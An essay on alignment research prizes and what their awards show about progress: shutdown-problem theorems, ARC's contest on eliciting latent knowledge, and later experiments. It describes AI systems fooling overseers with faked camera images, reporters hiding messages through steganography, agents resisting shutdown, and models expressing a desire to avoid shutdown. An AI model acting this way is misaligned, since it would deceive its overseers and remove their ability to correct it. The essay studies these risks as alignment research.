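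The AI Alignment Awards drew 118 submissions. Seven won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000. The organisers also reported five honourable mentions of $1,000 each, but their list has six names.

The highest prize went to Elliott Thornley for work on the shutdown problem. Soares and colleagues had shown in 2015 that the problem is hard for agents that maximise an expected score. Thornley proved two theorems that extend the difficulty to agents meeting weaker conditions. Roughly, the more useful such an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. Thornley then looked among these conditions for one that a designer could do without, and chose completeness, the assumption that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

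Someone choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference, and may still have none after the law firm adds $100 to the salary. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would make them choose law. Thornley calls this kind of insensitivity a preferential gap, and proposes building agents that have one between any two sequences of events in which the button is pressed at different times. The factory system described earlier would then have no reason to give up a point of output to delay its shutdown, because it would not prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one. To train these gaps, designers would put the agent in the same situation many times and reward it for choosing shorter and longer runs equally often. Thornley warned that an agent might lose its gaps as it became more capable. Soares, one of the judges, called the entry a great start but wanted it to be shorter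 and to explain in more depth what happens to an agent that breaks the usual axioms of rational choice.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two attractive conditions on an agent contradict each other. Under the first, if two actions carry the same probability of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher average score. Under the second, if one action scores higher than another when a shutdown happens and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action. An agent that meets the second condition will never pay to change the probability of a shutdown. Snyder's proof uses one decision with four possible actions, and these invented numbers show how such a decision can work:

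| Action | Probability of shutdown | Score with shutdown | Score without | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first condition makes the agent prefer A to B, and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C, and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so every workable design has to break one of the conditions. Armstrong's utility indifference, for example, makes an agent consider only the score without a shutdown, so the agent picks B over A and breaks the first. Soares expected the result to be useful as a quick test of which condition a proposal breaks.

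Snyder's result hardly needed a panel, since anyone can check the circle in a minute. For other entries, the judges had to rely much more on their own opinion. John Wentworth, a judge, wrote that Thane Ruthenis's proposal on goal misgeneralisation was not particularly promising, as Ruthenis recognised, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. It won $11,000. The main idea in Paul de Font-Reaulx's entry was about representing how some values serve others. Wentworth found it interesting and new to him, though he saw little technical development. A reader replied that the computer scientist Yoav Shoham had already done some work on the idea. De Font-Reaulx won $5,000.

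The other three winning entries received $6,000 each, and the judge Richard Ngo commented on all of them. Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa proposed explaining an agent's behaviour through a series of ever simpler circuits, which Ngo thought rough but worth investigating. Elliot Nelson suggested making shutdown attractive by letting an agent expect that people would correct its beliefs before restarting it. Ethan Perez and three colleagues submitted an experimental paper in which language models wrote 154 sets of test questions. They found, among other things, that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. The panel was comparing a finished experiment with speculative theory, so the equal payments can hardly mean that both advanced alignment by the same amount.

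An early version of the rules, which the organisers later replaced, gave 25% of the marks for understanding the problem, 50% for explaining how the proposal would help, and 25% for explaining its limitations. An entrant could have scored very well with an idea that did not work. This makes sense in a search for talent but would be a poor measure of progress. Wentworth's comment on Ruthenis suggests that the final judging had similar priorities.

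### Who should sit on the panel

The organisers had announced Ngo, Soares, Wentworth and Lauro Langosco as the four judges. A commenter named Jan, who worked in a machine-learning lab, skimmed their publication records and counted one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference among all four. Jan did not doubt that they could judge the contest well, but worried that outsiders would conclude that the alignment community, despite having hundreds of thousands of dollars, could not find a senior machine-learning researcher willing to take its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, a machine-learning researcher, agreed that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small circle would look suspicious. He was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, and thought its partly numerical criteria, larger panel and outside reviewers reduced the problem.

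The organisers replied that they had picked people who were among the few to have thought hard about these two problems. Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares was first author of a foundational paper on corrigibility. The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a more diverse panel would be preferable, other things being equal, but they thought the core problems of alignment were not yet "sufficiently well-operationalized" for exact grading. Jan was unconvinced, and guessed that more than 60% of the people in the lab would react badly to the list of judges.

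Appearances matter for recruiting, but Koen Holtman, who wrote *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, raised an objection that matters more for measuring progress. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that only a scientific revolution could solve alignment, and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals. Holtman considered the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved, and cited papers with mathematical constructions as evidence. Someone who agreed with him would have thought much of the contest was about a problem that had already been solved. The choice of winners therefore depended on which problems the panel already considered open, and the organisers had largely determined that when they chose the panel.

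The organisers' defence was fair for most of goal misgeneralisation, but less convincing for shutdown, where Soares and colleagues had published formal requirements seven years earlier. The organisers could have offered a separate prize for a design that provably met those requirements, and left the panel to judge the rest.

### ALTER's prize for new mathematics

Kosoy's agenda, which won the third round, aims to build a mathematical theory of learning agents that is strong enough to determine when such an agent is aligned. In September 2022, ALTER opened a later contest specifically for this agenda, offering $50,000 for the best substantial contribution, with a deadline more than a year away.

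The eligible topics included a mathematical definition of intelligence, models of value learning based on that definition, and the behaviour of learning agents in large populations. Entrants could also work on reinforcement learning with "traps", actions that an agent can never undo. Several topics came from infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of how to learn about a world too complicated for the learner to describe fully.

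To win, an entry had to contain either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or a new and unexpected definition with many natural properties. As examples, Kosoy named four earlier results that would have qualified when they were new. She would select three finalists, and four judges would each score every finalist from 0 to 4. If no finalist received at least 12 of the 16 possible points, the main prize would not be awarded. ALTER's employees, grantees and board members, the judges, and their close relatives could not enter.

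ALTER received exactly one submission, and the judges decided that it did not merit the prize.

This does not show that the topics were too hard, because few people knew the mathematics well enough to enter, and the ban on anyone ALTER supported probably excluded some of them. Kosoy mainly wanted the contest to find researchers whom ALTER could hire and who could work with little guidance, so she promised no mentoring, which may have put off others. Lack of interest was not the obstacle, since ALTER reported that well over 100 people had responded by the end of 2023 to a separate call for those interested in mathematical alignment. ALTER has since run a different prize, for AI safety research done in Israel, and reported that it had chosen a winner (ALTER, 2026).

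### What became of the winning entries

The AI Alignment Prize is old enough for a rough test of whether judges can recognise lasting work. If they can, researchers should still be using the winning entries.

Several of its winners did have a lasting influence. Garrabrant's taxonomy became a joint paper with David Manheim within months. Manheim explained in a comment under the first-round results from Mowshowitz and colleagues that he and Garrabrant had left AI out of the paper, partly because they found it hard to agree on that part and partly to interest a wider audience. Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency" reorganised the field of agent foundations, as described earlier. Carey and Everitt, who had won in different rounds, went on to write *Human Control* (2023), which gives conditions under which utility indifference works.

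Turner's winning posts in the third round were about whitelisting, in which an agent may cause only the kinds of change on an approved list. Half a year later Turner won again with a different idea, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve other goals. Turner and colleagues later tested that penalty in simulated environments. Attainable utility preservation largely replaced whitelisting, so the whitelisting posts were useful mainly as a step. They also helped start Turner's career, since Turner had developed whitelisting for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. By the time of the second prize, Turner was a former CHAI intern (CHAI, 2019).

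Kosoy's agenda was still receiving funding five years later. At the end of 2023, ALTER reported a grant of $316,900 for learning-theoretic and mathematical alignment research. In mid-2024, it said the work it was coordinating had promising directions but no additional concrete outputs. The judges were right that the essay contained ideas for future research, but funding alone does not show that those ideas worked.

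LessWrong's users also vote each year on which older posts have held up best. Among 20 AI posts from 2018, they ranked the first part of "Embedded Agency" first and *Robustness to Scale*, one of the four posts Garrabrant entered in the second round, sixth. This is weaker support than it looks, because the voters and the judges belonged to the same community. When Garrabrant himself ranked his four posts by the importance of their insights, his order was the exact reverse of their order by readers' votes at the time, with *Robustness to Scale*, the readers' favourite, in last place.

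To know whether winning predicted later success, one would also have to follow the losing entries, some of which did well. Oesterheld's second-round paper about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code won nothing but later appeared in a journal. In the same round, Armstrong entered a proof that nobody can deduce a person's preferences from behaviour without assumptions about how rational the person is. The announcement instead singled out his post on resolving conflicts between human values, but NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the proof that year.

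The winners had other advantages too. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner had a part in eight of the 17 awards, worth $38,000 of the $60,000. Garrabrant and Kosoy already worked at MIRI and would have continued without a prize. Their work may have lasted only because full-time researchers tend to follow up their own ideas. A fairer test would be to have a new panel read all the entries, with the names removed, and judge which ones proved useful. This would still be possible for many entries, because entrants had to post their work publicly and often linked to it in the comments.

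The winners of the AI Alignment Awards have had less time. Thornley has published the shutdown theorems in a philosophy journal and, with colleagues, used a reward for balanced choices to train simple agents in grid worlds. This later work is encouraging for the panel's top choice, but one case is not enough to judge how well the panel ranked the other entries.

### Attention, standards and one essay

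The number of entries in a contest depends heavily on how hard it is to enter, so it is a weak sign of how much alignment theory people were producing. The AI Alignment Awards drew 118 entries of about a page each from a public that included complete beginners. ALTER asked for a difficult theorem and drew one entry, although its prize was larger than any the Awards actually paid. Publicity also affects the number. After the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, one reader had only just realised that blog posts counted. Another had ignored the original call but decided to take part after seeing the results, partly because they had argued as an equal with one of the winners.

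The sums paid depend on the judges' standards and on what the organisers promised beforehand. Mowshowitz and Slepnev guaranteed a minimum of $10,000 in each of the last three rounds, so they would have paid at least that much even if no entry had been good. ALTER guaranteed nothing and paid nothing. If the two contests had swapped rules, the payments would have been quite different for the same research. The AI Alignment Awards paid at most $16,000 out of a possible $100,000, which shows that the judges considered no entry exceptional, but a different panel might have disagreed. After a similar contest in 2023, for essays challenging Open Philanthropy's views on AI, an organiser there said that other employees might have chosen other winners, and did not think the winning essays had changed the judges' views very much.

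Neither figure includes the work a contest prompts, which may be its most valuable effect. Garrabrant said his taxonomy had sat in a drafts folder for months, about 20% written, and would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize. Finishing it got him writing in public and led to his later posts.

Kosoy made a similar remark when the prize closed. She thought that without it she would probably not have written the essay on her research agenda, or would have written it much later, because she was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems. She attributed this partly to objective reasons and partly to what motivated her, and in hindsight thought the essay had been worth the time regardless of the prize. This is one person's recollection, and another reader reported considering writing something for the money but not doing it. Still, Kosoy's case is a clear example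 of a prize correcting an imbalance. In the earlier model of divided effort, a reward for countable results can draw a researcher away from conceptual work. Kosoy was already inclined towards countable results, and a panel free to reward an explanation drew her towards conceptual work.

The essay would not have counted in a tally of theorems. It probably would not have qualified for the prize that Kosoy later designed for ALTER either, because it explains why certain problems matter but contains no difficult theorem or new definition.

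## The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to report what it knows. The main question for the judges was whether they could already describe a situation in which an entrant's idea would fail. This was narrower than deciding how good an entry was, as judges of most earlier contests had to do. ARC rewarded more than fifty proposals, and the problem remained unsolved.

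### The diamond and the cameras

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system operates the defences that protect a diamond from thieves. The system's main part is a predictor, a model that takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the actions that lead to them.

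Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief leave with the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both predicted videos show a diamond, so people rate them equally. More cameras would make the trick harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for ways to fool the cameras.

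The predictor must in some sense represent the theft, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show after the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. People would train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones.

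Two different kinds of reporter would answer all the easy cases correctly. A direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label the case correctly? |
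|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

Labelling mistakes make it harder to train a direct translator. Suppose a fake image fools people in 10 of 10,000 training videos. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,990, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem is already hard when every label is right.

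To make their examples precise, they suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables whose arrows and probabilities show how each variable depends on others. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. Translation is then simple, because it only requires finding the point that contains the diamond and seeing which of the person's values it matches.

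Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) gets much harder if the predictor's variables have no obvious relation to human concepts, which Christiano and colleagues call an ontology mismatch. They considered this a crucial part of ELK but could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Anyone weighting the parts of ELK by importance would therefore have started with a tenfold uncertainty about this one.

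### Builder and breaker

ARC tests ideas for ELK with a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". One researcher can play both parts. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training on easy questions.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works and how people reason.
3. The builder describes the good reporter that the strategy should produce in that world.
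4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that the strategy would produce the good reporter after all.

Whoever loses the argument has to try again, the breaker with another world or the builder with another strategy. A wrong answer counts against a strategy only if it is unambiguously wrong and the model understands the question and knows that its answer is wrong. The breaker does not have to show that the world is likely.

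One of ARC's own ideas was to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whereas a direct translator needs only the rules for finding a few concepts inside the predictor, so the translator ought to be simpler. The breaker replies with an enormous predictor that represents the world as low-level physics. As the predictor grows, the rule for working out how many people are in a room eventually becomes longer than the whole model of human thought, and the penalty then selects the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example "isn't particularly realistic", but it is enough to defeat the strategy.

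They chose such a strict standard because they feared that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also expected the worst case to be quicker to study, because researchers can settle simple hypothetical cases on paper without waiting for experiments.

### The disappearing screen

Sam Marks entered a good proposal, which was that a reporter's answers should not change abruptly when the world has changed only a little.

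Suppose a robber steals the diamond after raising a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt and half as long in each attempt after that, so it takes about 4 milliseconds in the ninth and about 2 in the tenth. If the camera takes a picture every 3 milliseconds, it always catches the screen moving in the ninth attempt but can miss it in the tenth.

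These two attempts are physically almost the same. A direct translator reports the theft in both. A human simulator reports it in the first nine attempts, when a person watching the video would notice the screen, but reports in the tenth that the diamond is safe. Marks proposed penalising such jumps. The simplest version compares pairs of cases in which the predictor's activations (the numbers it computes internally) are very close. If a reporter loses a point whenever its answer changes between two successive attempts, the translator loses nothing and the simulator loses one point.

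The breaker replies with a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Suppose a screen hides the pedestal and shows a diamond in two cases. In one, the predictor's description includes "the diamond is on the pedestal", and in the other "the diamond is not on the pedestal". The two descriptions differ by one word, so they count as similar under the penalty. The direct translator loses a point for answering yes and then no, while the human simulator answers yes both times and loses nothing, so the penalty now favours the wrong reporter. The simulator's second answer is also unambiguously wrong and contradicts a sentence in the predictor's description, so this is a valid counterexample.

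The builder could try to train the predictor to use a smoother representation. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it is unclear whether one always exists, and the world may not be smooth enough. For instance, if a ball barely clears a ledge, a tiny change in its momentum can greatly change where it is a few seconds later. ARC did not rule out a better definition of continuity, but had not found one.

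ARC paid Marks $20,000, the highest prize that anyone received.

### Rules and payments

Entrants had to propose a strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had already published, but the strategy did not have to solve ELK. To defeat it, the breaker would need to add something new to the imagined world. ARC summarised the published counterexamples as nine features that a difficult world could have, such as a predictor of unlimited size or tampering that nobody could ever detect. It promised $5,000 for meeting this requirement, and up to $50,000 for a proposal ARC had not considered that either seemed sufficiently promising or took a new idea to defeat. Promising ideas that ARC already knew could earn an amount in between.

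The standard for winning could rise during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might post a counterexample that later entries also had to handle, so an idea that would have won in January could fail in February.

ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers entries up to 14 January. ARC reported judging 30 proposals from 25 people and paying $70,000 to eight of them, although its list has only seven names. ARC would have paid another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he was on its board.

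By the deadline on 15 February, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Some simple arithmetic helps to interpret these figures:

- ARC rewarded 56 of the 197 proposals, or 28%. Only 16% won a main prize.
- Without the $24,000 for honourable mentions, the main prizes came to $250,000, an average of about $7,800. That is much closer to the minimum than to the $50,000 maximum.
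- If the 197 proposals include the first 30, ARC paid about $2,300 per proposal in the first round and $1,200 afterwards.

The average payment could have fallen even if later ideas were no worse. ARC admitted that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and new counterexamples may have made prizes harder to win.

ARC could pay a great deal of money to many entrants without anyone solving the problem, because a winning proposal only had to make the breaker find a new counterexample. An entrant kept the prize even after ARC found that counterexample and the strategy failed.

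### Seven strategies behind 32 prizes

ARC grouped the proposals by the counterexamples that defeated them. This grouping is probably a better record of the contest than the number of prizes, because it shows how many different ideas people had and why each one fell short. The table lists the seven strategies ARC discussed under its main prizes and how many people or teams it named for each.

| Strategy | Named | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
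|---|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | 16 | True answers contain useful information | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Penalise abrupt changes in answers | 1 | Only the simulator changes its answer when tampering becomes invisible | A small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world |
| Penalise reliance on many parts of the predictor | 6 | The simulator needs to know what the video shows | A few parts may reveal what a person will believe before they reveal the truth |
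| Compress the predictor's state | 2 | Compression could discard the details needed to simulate a person | The compressor simulates the person itself and stores the resulting beliefs |
| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, then check whether the other answers still make sense | 1 | A translator's answers depend on how the predictor models causes | The reporter detects the alteration and invents plausible consequences |
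| Train a series of reporters for ever stronger predictors | 3 | Small updates might preserve honesty | A stronger predictor may model the world in an entirely new way |
| Let the predictor give some of its work to a model that reasons like a person | None | Honest descriptions would get useful work out of the helper | The predictor invents a situation that makes the helper do unrelated calculations |

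More than half of the 29 names are in the first row. In the simplest version of that row's strategy, a second AI system tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. The reporter could cheat by hiding a message in its answers (steganography), for example by varying its phrasing. ARC gave only honourable mentions to proposals that this would defeat. Better entries removed everything but the meaning from the answers and checked them for consistency. To defeat these, ARC had to make a stronger assumption, that the reporter could hide its code in facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this assumption a substantial addition, so those entries won prizes.

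ARC was surprised by how similar the proposals were, and most explored approaches it had also considered. The similarity is only weak evidence that people had nearly run out of strategies, because the entrants had not worked independently. They had started from the same long report, and two of those named, Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, had already discussed it with its authors.

ARC also had to judge whether a counterexample was new. For one family of proposals, it found counterexamples that were "not technically the same" as an earlier one but had an identical structure. ARC was unsure whether that deserved a prize, but most of those proposals had other ingredients that took more work to defeat. It acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and said it did not plan to correct its mistakes because it lacked the time.

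At least one mistake came to light anyway, after an entrant complained that the published counterexamples did not defeat one of their proposals. After a long exchange, an ARC researcher realised that they had been looking at a different submission from the same person. The researcher agreed that the right one seemed more promising and sketched a new counterexample, but had not yet described it formally. The game can end with two incomplete arguments and no agreed winner, which could hardly happen with a computer-checked proof.

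### A quarter of a prize

Before the contest, ARC had also awarded $11,000 to four people for existing proposals. The largest prize, $5,000, went to David Dalrymple. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Dalrymple estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He had therefore suggested giving Viteri 25% of the prize, or $1,250, and believed ARC had done so. Viteri also won $10,000 in the first round for a full proposal.

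Dalrymple based the figure on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the value of joint work. It averages what each person adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. The idea is worth 1. Dalrymple alone would have had it with probability one half, so his work alone is worth 1/2. Viteri's comment alone would not have produced it, so Viteri adds 0 if he comes first and 1/2 if he comes second. His average is 1/4, which leaves Dalrymple with 3/4.

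The answer depends heavily on Dalrymple's estimate. If he had thought himself only a tenth as likely to have the idea without the comment, Viteri's share would have been 45%. The answer also depends on who counts as a contributor. Dalrymple could hardly have proposed a strategy without ARC's account of the problem. If ARC counts as a third, indispensable contributor, Viteri's share falls to one sixth, and Dalrymple and ARC get five twelfths each.

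This matters to anyone who uses prizes to compare researchers, although it doesn't change how much ARC paid. Someone whose comment made a winning proposal possible would get no credit in a record of winning proposals, and the person best placed to notice the omission would usually lose money by mentioning it.

### Progress without a solution

Prize money is an unreliable measure of progress because the amount awarded depends on what the sponsor chooses to reward. ARC's contest paid out more than four times as much in two months as the AI Alignment Prize, which paid $60,000 in over a year. But ARC chose to pay for each proposal that needed a new counterexample. If it had paid only for strategies it could not defeat, it would have awarded nothing for the same 197 proposals.

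The unclaimed $50,000 prize is more informative. ARC had reserved it for ideas that were new to ARC and either especially promising or especially hard to defeat, and apparently no proposal qualified. This is still uncertain evidence, because ARC decided what was promising, and because it did find perspectives, tricks and counterexamples in the submissions that it hadn't seen before.

Although nobody solved ELK, the contest did provide some evidence that the problem has no easy solution. If each of the 197 proposals had an independent 1% chance of finding a simple trick that worked, the probability that all of them would miss it is only 14%. With a 0.1% chance per proposal, that probability rises to 82%, so the contest provides very little evidence about ideas that are that hard to find. It provides even less if the entrants all thought along the same lines.

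Before the contest, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or understand clearly what makes it difficult. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) quotes Mark Xu's assessment from April that, after about nine months of work, ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not found a fundamental obstacle. Xu put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. Ruling out a simple trick is some progress, but the goal was loose enough that ARC could probably have claimed to meet it with less.

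The contest may have succeeded in its educational aim. One entrant who won nothing wrote that they had spent a lot of time on ideas that led nowhere but had learned some basics of machine learning. Jacob Hilton, who won in the first round, later worked at ARC on the conjecture about squared error. ARC might have hired him anyway, and a fair assessment would require knowing what the other entrants went on to do.

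### The limits of a worst-case test

A worst-case test doesn't distinguish between a strategy that would fail in half of all realistic cases and one that would fail in one out of a million, because the breaker defeats both. A field could therefore spend years making its methods far more reliable, and the game would still record only failures. Christiano and colleagues thought that even simple approaches might be useful in practice, but the game doesn't measure practical usefulness.

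Some counterexamples also rely on extreme possibilities. One group of entrants proposed detecting a human simulator by checking whether it would help another model predict human behaviour. ARC replied that the simulator could be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could adapt it to another purpose. A reader cited an estimate that the strongest known kind of obfuscation would take about 10²⁷ years to apply to a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. An ARC researcher answered that simpler scrambling should suffice, and that the time required did not matter in principle because translation could be arbitrarily harder than simulation. The reader accepted this under the contest's rules but still expected that people would be able to interpret the network in practice. Both positions are reasonable, and the disagreement shows that a proposal's failure under those rules may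 reveal little about the AI systems people actually build.

A successful strategy would also be ambiguous evidence of progress. ARC was looking for a strategy to which it could not think of a counterexample. Whether a strategy passes this test depends partly on how inventive the person looking for counterexamples is, and someone could still find one the following year.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that even a good reporter would help much. In remarks quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he imagined a system that suddenly becomes far more capable and invents its own concepts. The reporter might then become unable to interpret the system just when people most needed it. A reporter that kept up would be so capable that people would have to worry about keeping it honest. ARC, by contrast, considered worst-case ELK one of the most exciting open problems in alignment theory. Someone who agreed with Soares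 would give a solution much less weight than ARC would, even if it clearly met ARC's test.

### From the vault to heuristic arguments

Later in 2022, ARC turned to a more mathematical question. ARC's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* introduces a problem that ARC called "currently central" to its approach to ELK: how to make uncertain estimates from arguments that fall short of proof. Such arguments often start from the assumption that two quantities X and Y are unrelated, so that the average of their product is the product of their averages:

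E[XY] = E[X] E[Y].

Suppose each of two parts of a neural network is active on 10% of inputs. Without further information, you would estimate that both are active at the same time on 1% of inputs. If someone points out that both respond to the same feature of the input, the estimate should rise, to as much as 10%. People reason like this all the time, but there was no general theory of how an argument should change such an estimate.

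A good explanation of why a predictor predicts an image of the diamond might reveal when the reason has changed. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the task of distinguishing a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. Normally, the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. If it predicts the same image for a different reason, people could treat the case as suspicious, even without a reporter to tell them what had happened. The no-coincidence conjecture discussed earlier came out of the same search for explanations of what networks do.

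By June 2026 this application had become less important to ARC. Winer describes mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to check whether outputs look good "for the right reasons", and lists it as the only optional ingredient of ARC's plan. Most of the technical progress he reports is on the mechanistic estimators described earlier. When ARC called its earlier prizes "more pedagogical or less central" in 2026, it presumably meant that this one was pedagogical, because ELK was plainly central in 2022. Teaching had been a stated aim from the start, so ARC was not just making an excuse afterwards.

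A tally of open problems would still list ELK as open, because ARC changed direction without solving the problem or showing it to be impossible. Such tallies have no standard category for problems whose proposers now prefer to work on something else.

### A theorem and some experiments

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave the problem a formal definition. They represent the world as a diagram of causes and effects that includes the AI system's decisions and rewards. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. They then proved two results about training with feedback:

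- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system ends up giving the answers the evaluator would believe.
- Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a system may end up this way if there is any other situation in which the evaluator would be wrong. This holds for every training strategy that is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training.

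The second result holds because, as in the vault example, an honest system and one that imitates the evaluator both earn the highest possible reward in training, so a strategy that considers only performance could produce either. ARC had already advised entrants in 2022 that better data would probably not be enough and that they would need to look inside the model. The theorem usefully makes that advice precise. Despite what the title might suggest, it does not prove ELK impossible in general, because it does not rule out strategies that inspect a model's internal workings. It also shows only that ordinary training can go wrong, not that it is likely to.

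Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the AI system divide the world into the same variables. This sets aside ontology mismatch, which was the basis of all ARC's counterexamples in the contest. They propose no solution and hope that others will. Their result would still count as progress on ELK if progress were measured by theorems, but not if it were measured by solutions.

Experimenters have meanwhile studied an easier version of the problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a project motivated by the worry that nobody has a sure way to find out what trained models believe. In one kind of experiment, researchers train a "quirky" language model to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appears in the prompt. They then use only prompts without Bob to train a probe, a simple program that reads the model's activations. *Does Transformer Interpretability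 Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats an earlier experiment in which such probes recovered correct answers even when Bob appeared, so the model's activations contained the truth even when its answers were wrong.

The more recent *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternative persona inside a model to reveal what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) locates knowledge in a model's activations, tests whether it is genuine, and brings it out without changing the model's weights. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's visible answer was wrong or evasive. A percentage like this can improve from year to year, which ARC's game does not allow. However, researchers can calculate it only if they know the right answers, and ELK is about questions whose answers nobody can check. A method could therefore score 100% and still fail to reveal the hidden theft.

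One recent experiment closely resembles a strategy from ARC's contest. Some entrants suggested training a reporter on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to a perfect one. If each example were labeled with its evaluator, people could later ask for the answer a much better evaluator would approve. ARC objected that the reporter would probably just learn how the labels relate to the judgments it had seen, and would behave badly when given a label that could never have occurred in training.

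Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried a small version of this. They showed a language model one-digit sums, each with a user's answer, and asked it whether the answer was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how easily the imaginary evaluator was swayed. If those values are evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, so a model that cannot tell the evaluators apart gains nothing by being honest. Each prompt therefore included a description of the evaluator. After training, Harris and colleagues tested the model with a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who could not be swayed.

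Wrong agreement fell to 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit. In another test, they trained a model on politically slanted articles labeled by slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels, but the original model, before training on the slanted articles, was even-handed 82.0% of the time.

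These results show that a strategy can fail ARC's test and still work in practice some of the time. In the arithmetic experiment, which used one-digit sums that anyone can check, the model learned to use the labels well in six of the nine training runs and kept agreeing with wrong answers in the other three. The results do not answer ARC's objection, which concerns what could happen with a far more capable model and an evaluator better than any that exists.

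## A contest scored by computer: the 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's researchers judged the ELK prize themselves. For the 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge, they and AIcrowd used a program to do most of the judging. Entrants submit code that estimates a neural network's average output from its weights. The program compares the estimates with reference answers and counts how much arithmetic the code used.

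The contest uses very simple neural networks. In the early rounds, an input was a list of 256 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each layer computes 256 weighted sums of the numbers it receives, replaces negative sums with zero (ReLU), and passes the results to the next layer. The weights are also random, and the networks are untrained, so they do nothing useful. The task is to estimate the average of each of the last layer's outputs over all possible inputs.

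Anyone can estimate these averages by sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The squared error is proportional to 1/N for N inputs, so halving it takes twice as much computation. An entrant's computation budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times, and AIcrowd used about 15,000 times that budget to produce its reference answers by sampling. To beat sampling, an entry has to achieve a smaller error with the same amount of computation, for example by estimating the average from the weights.

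### From average outputs to rare disasters

ARC would eventually like to know whether an AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations. ARC doubts that running the system on a huge number of inputs would answer this, because a highly intelligent system may not be fooled by the tests. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare events. If a system does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it, but ten billion uses would cause about ten catastrophes.

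If an input scores 1 when it leads to a catastrophe and 0 when it doesn't, the average score over all inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. Someone who could calculate averages from a model's weights might therefore estimate the probability of an event that no test had triggered. Winer describes the hoped-for next step as continuing to train the model until this estimate is acceptably small.

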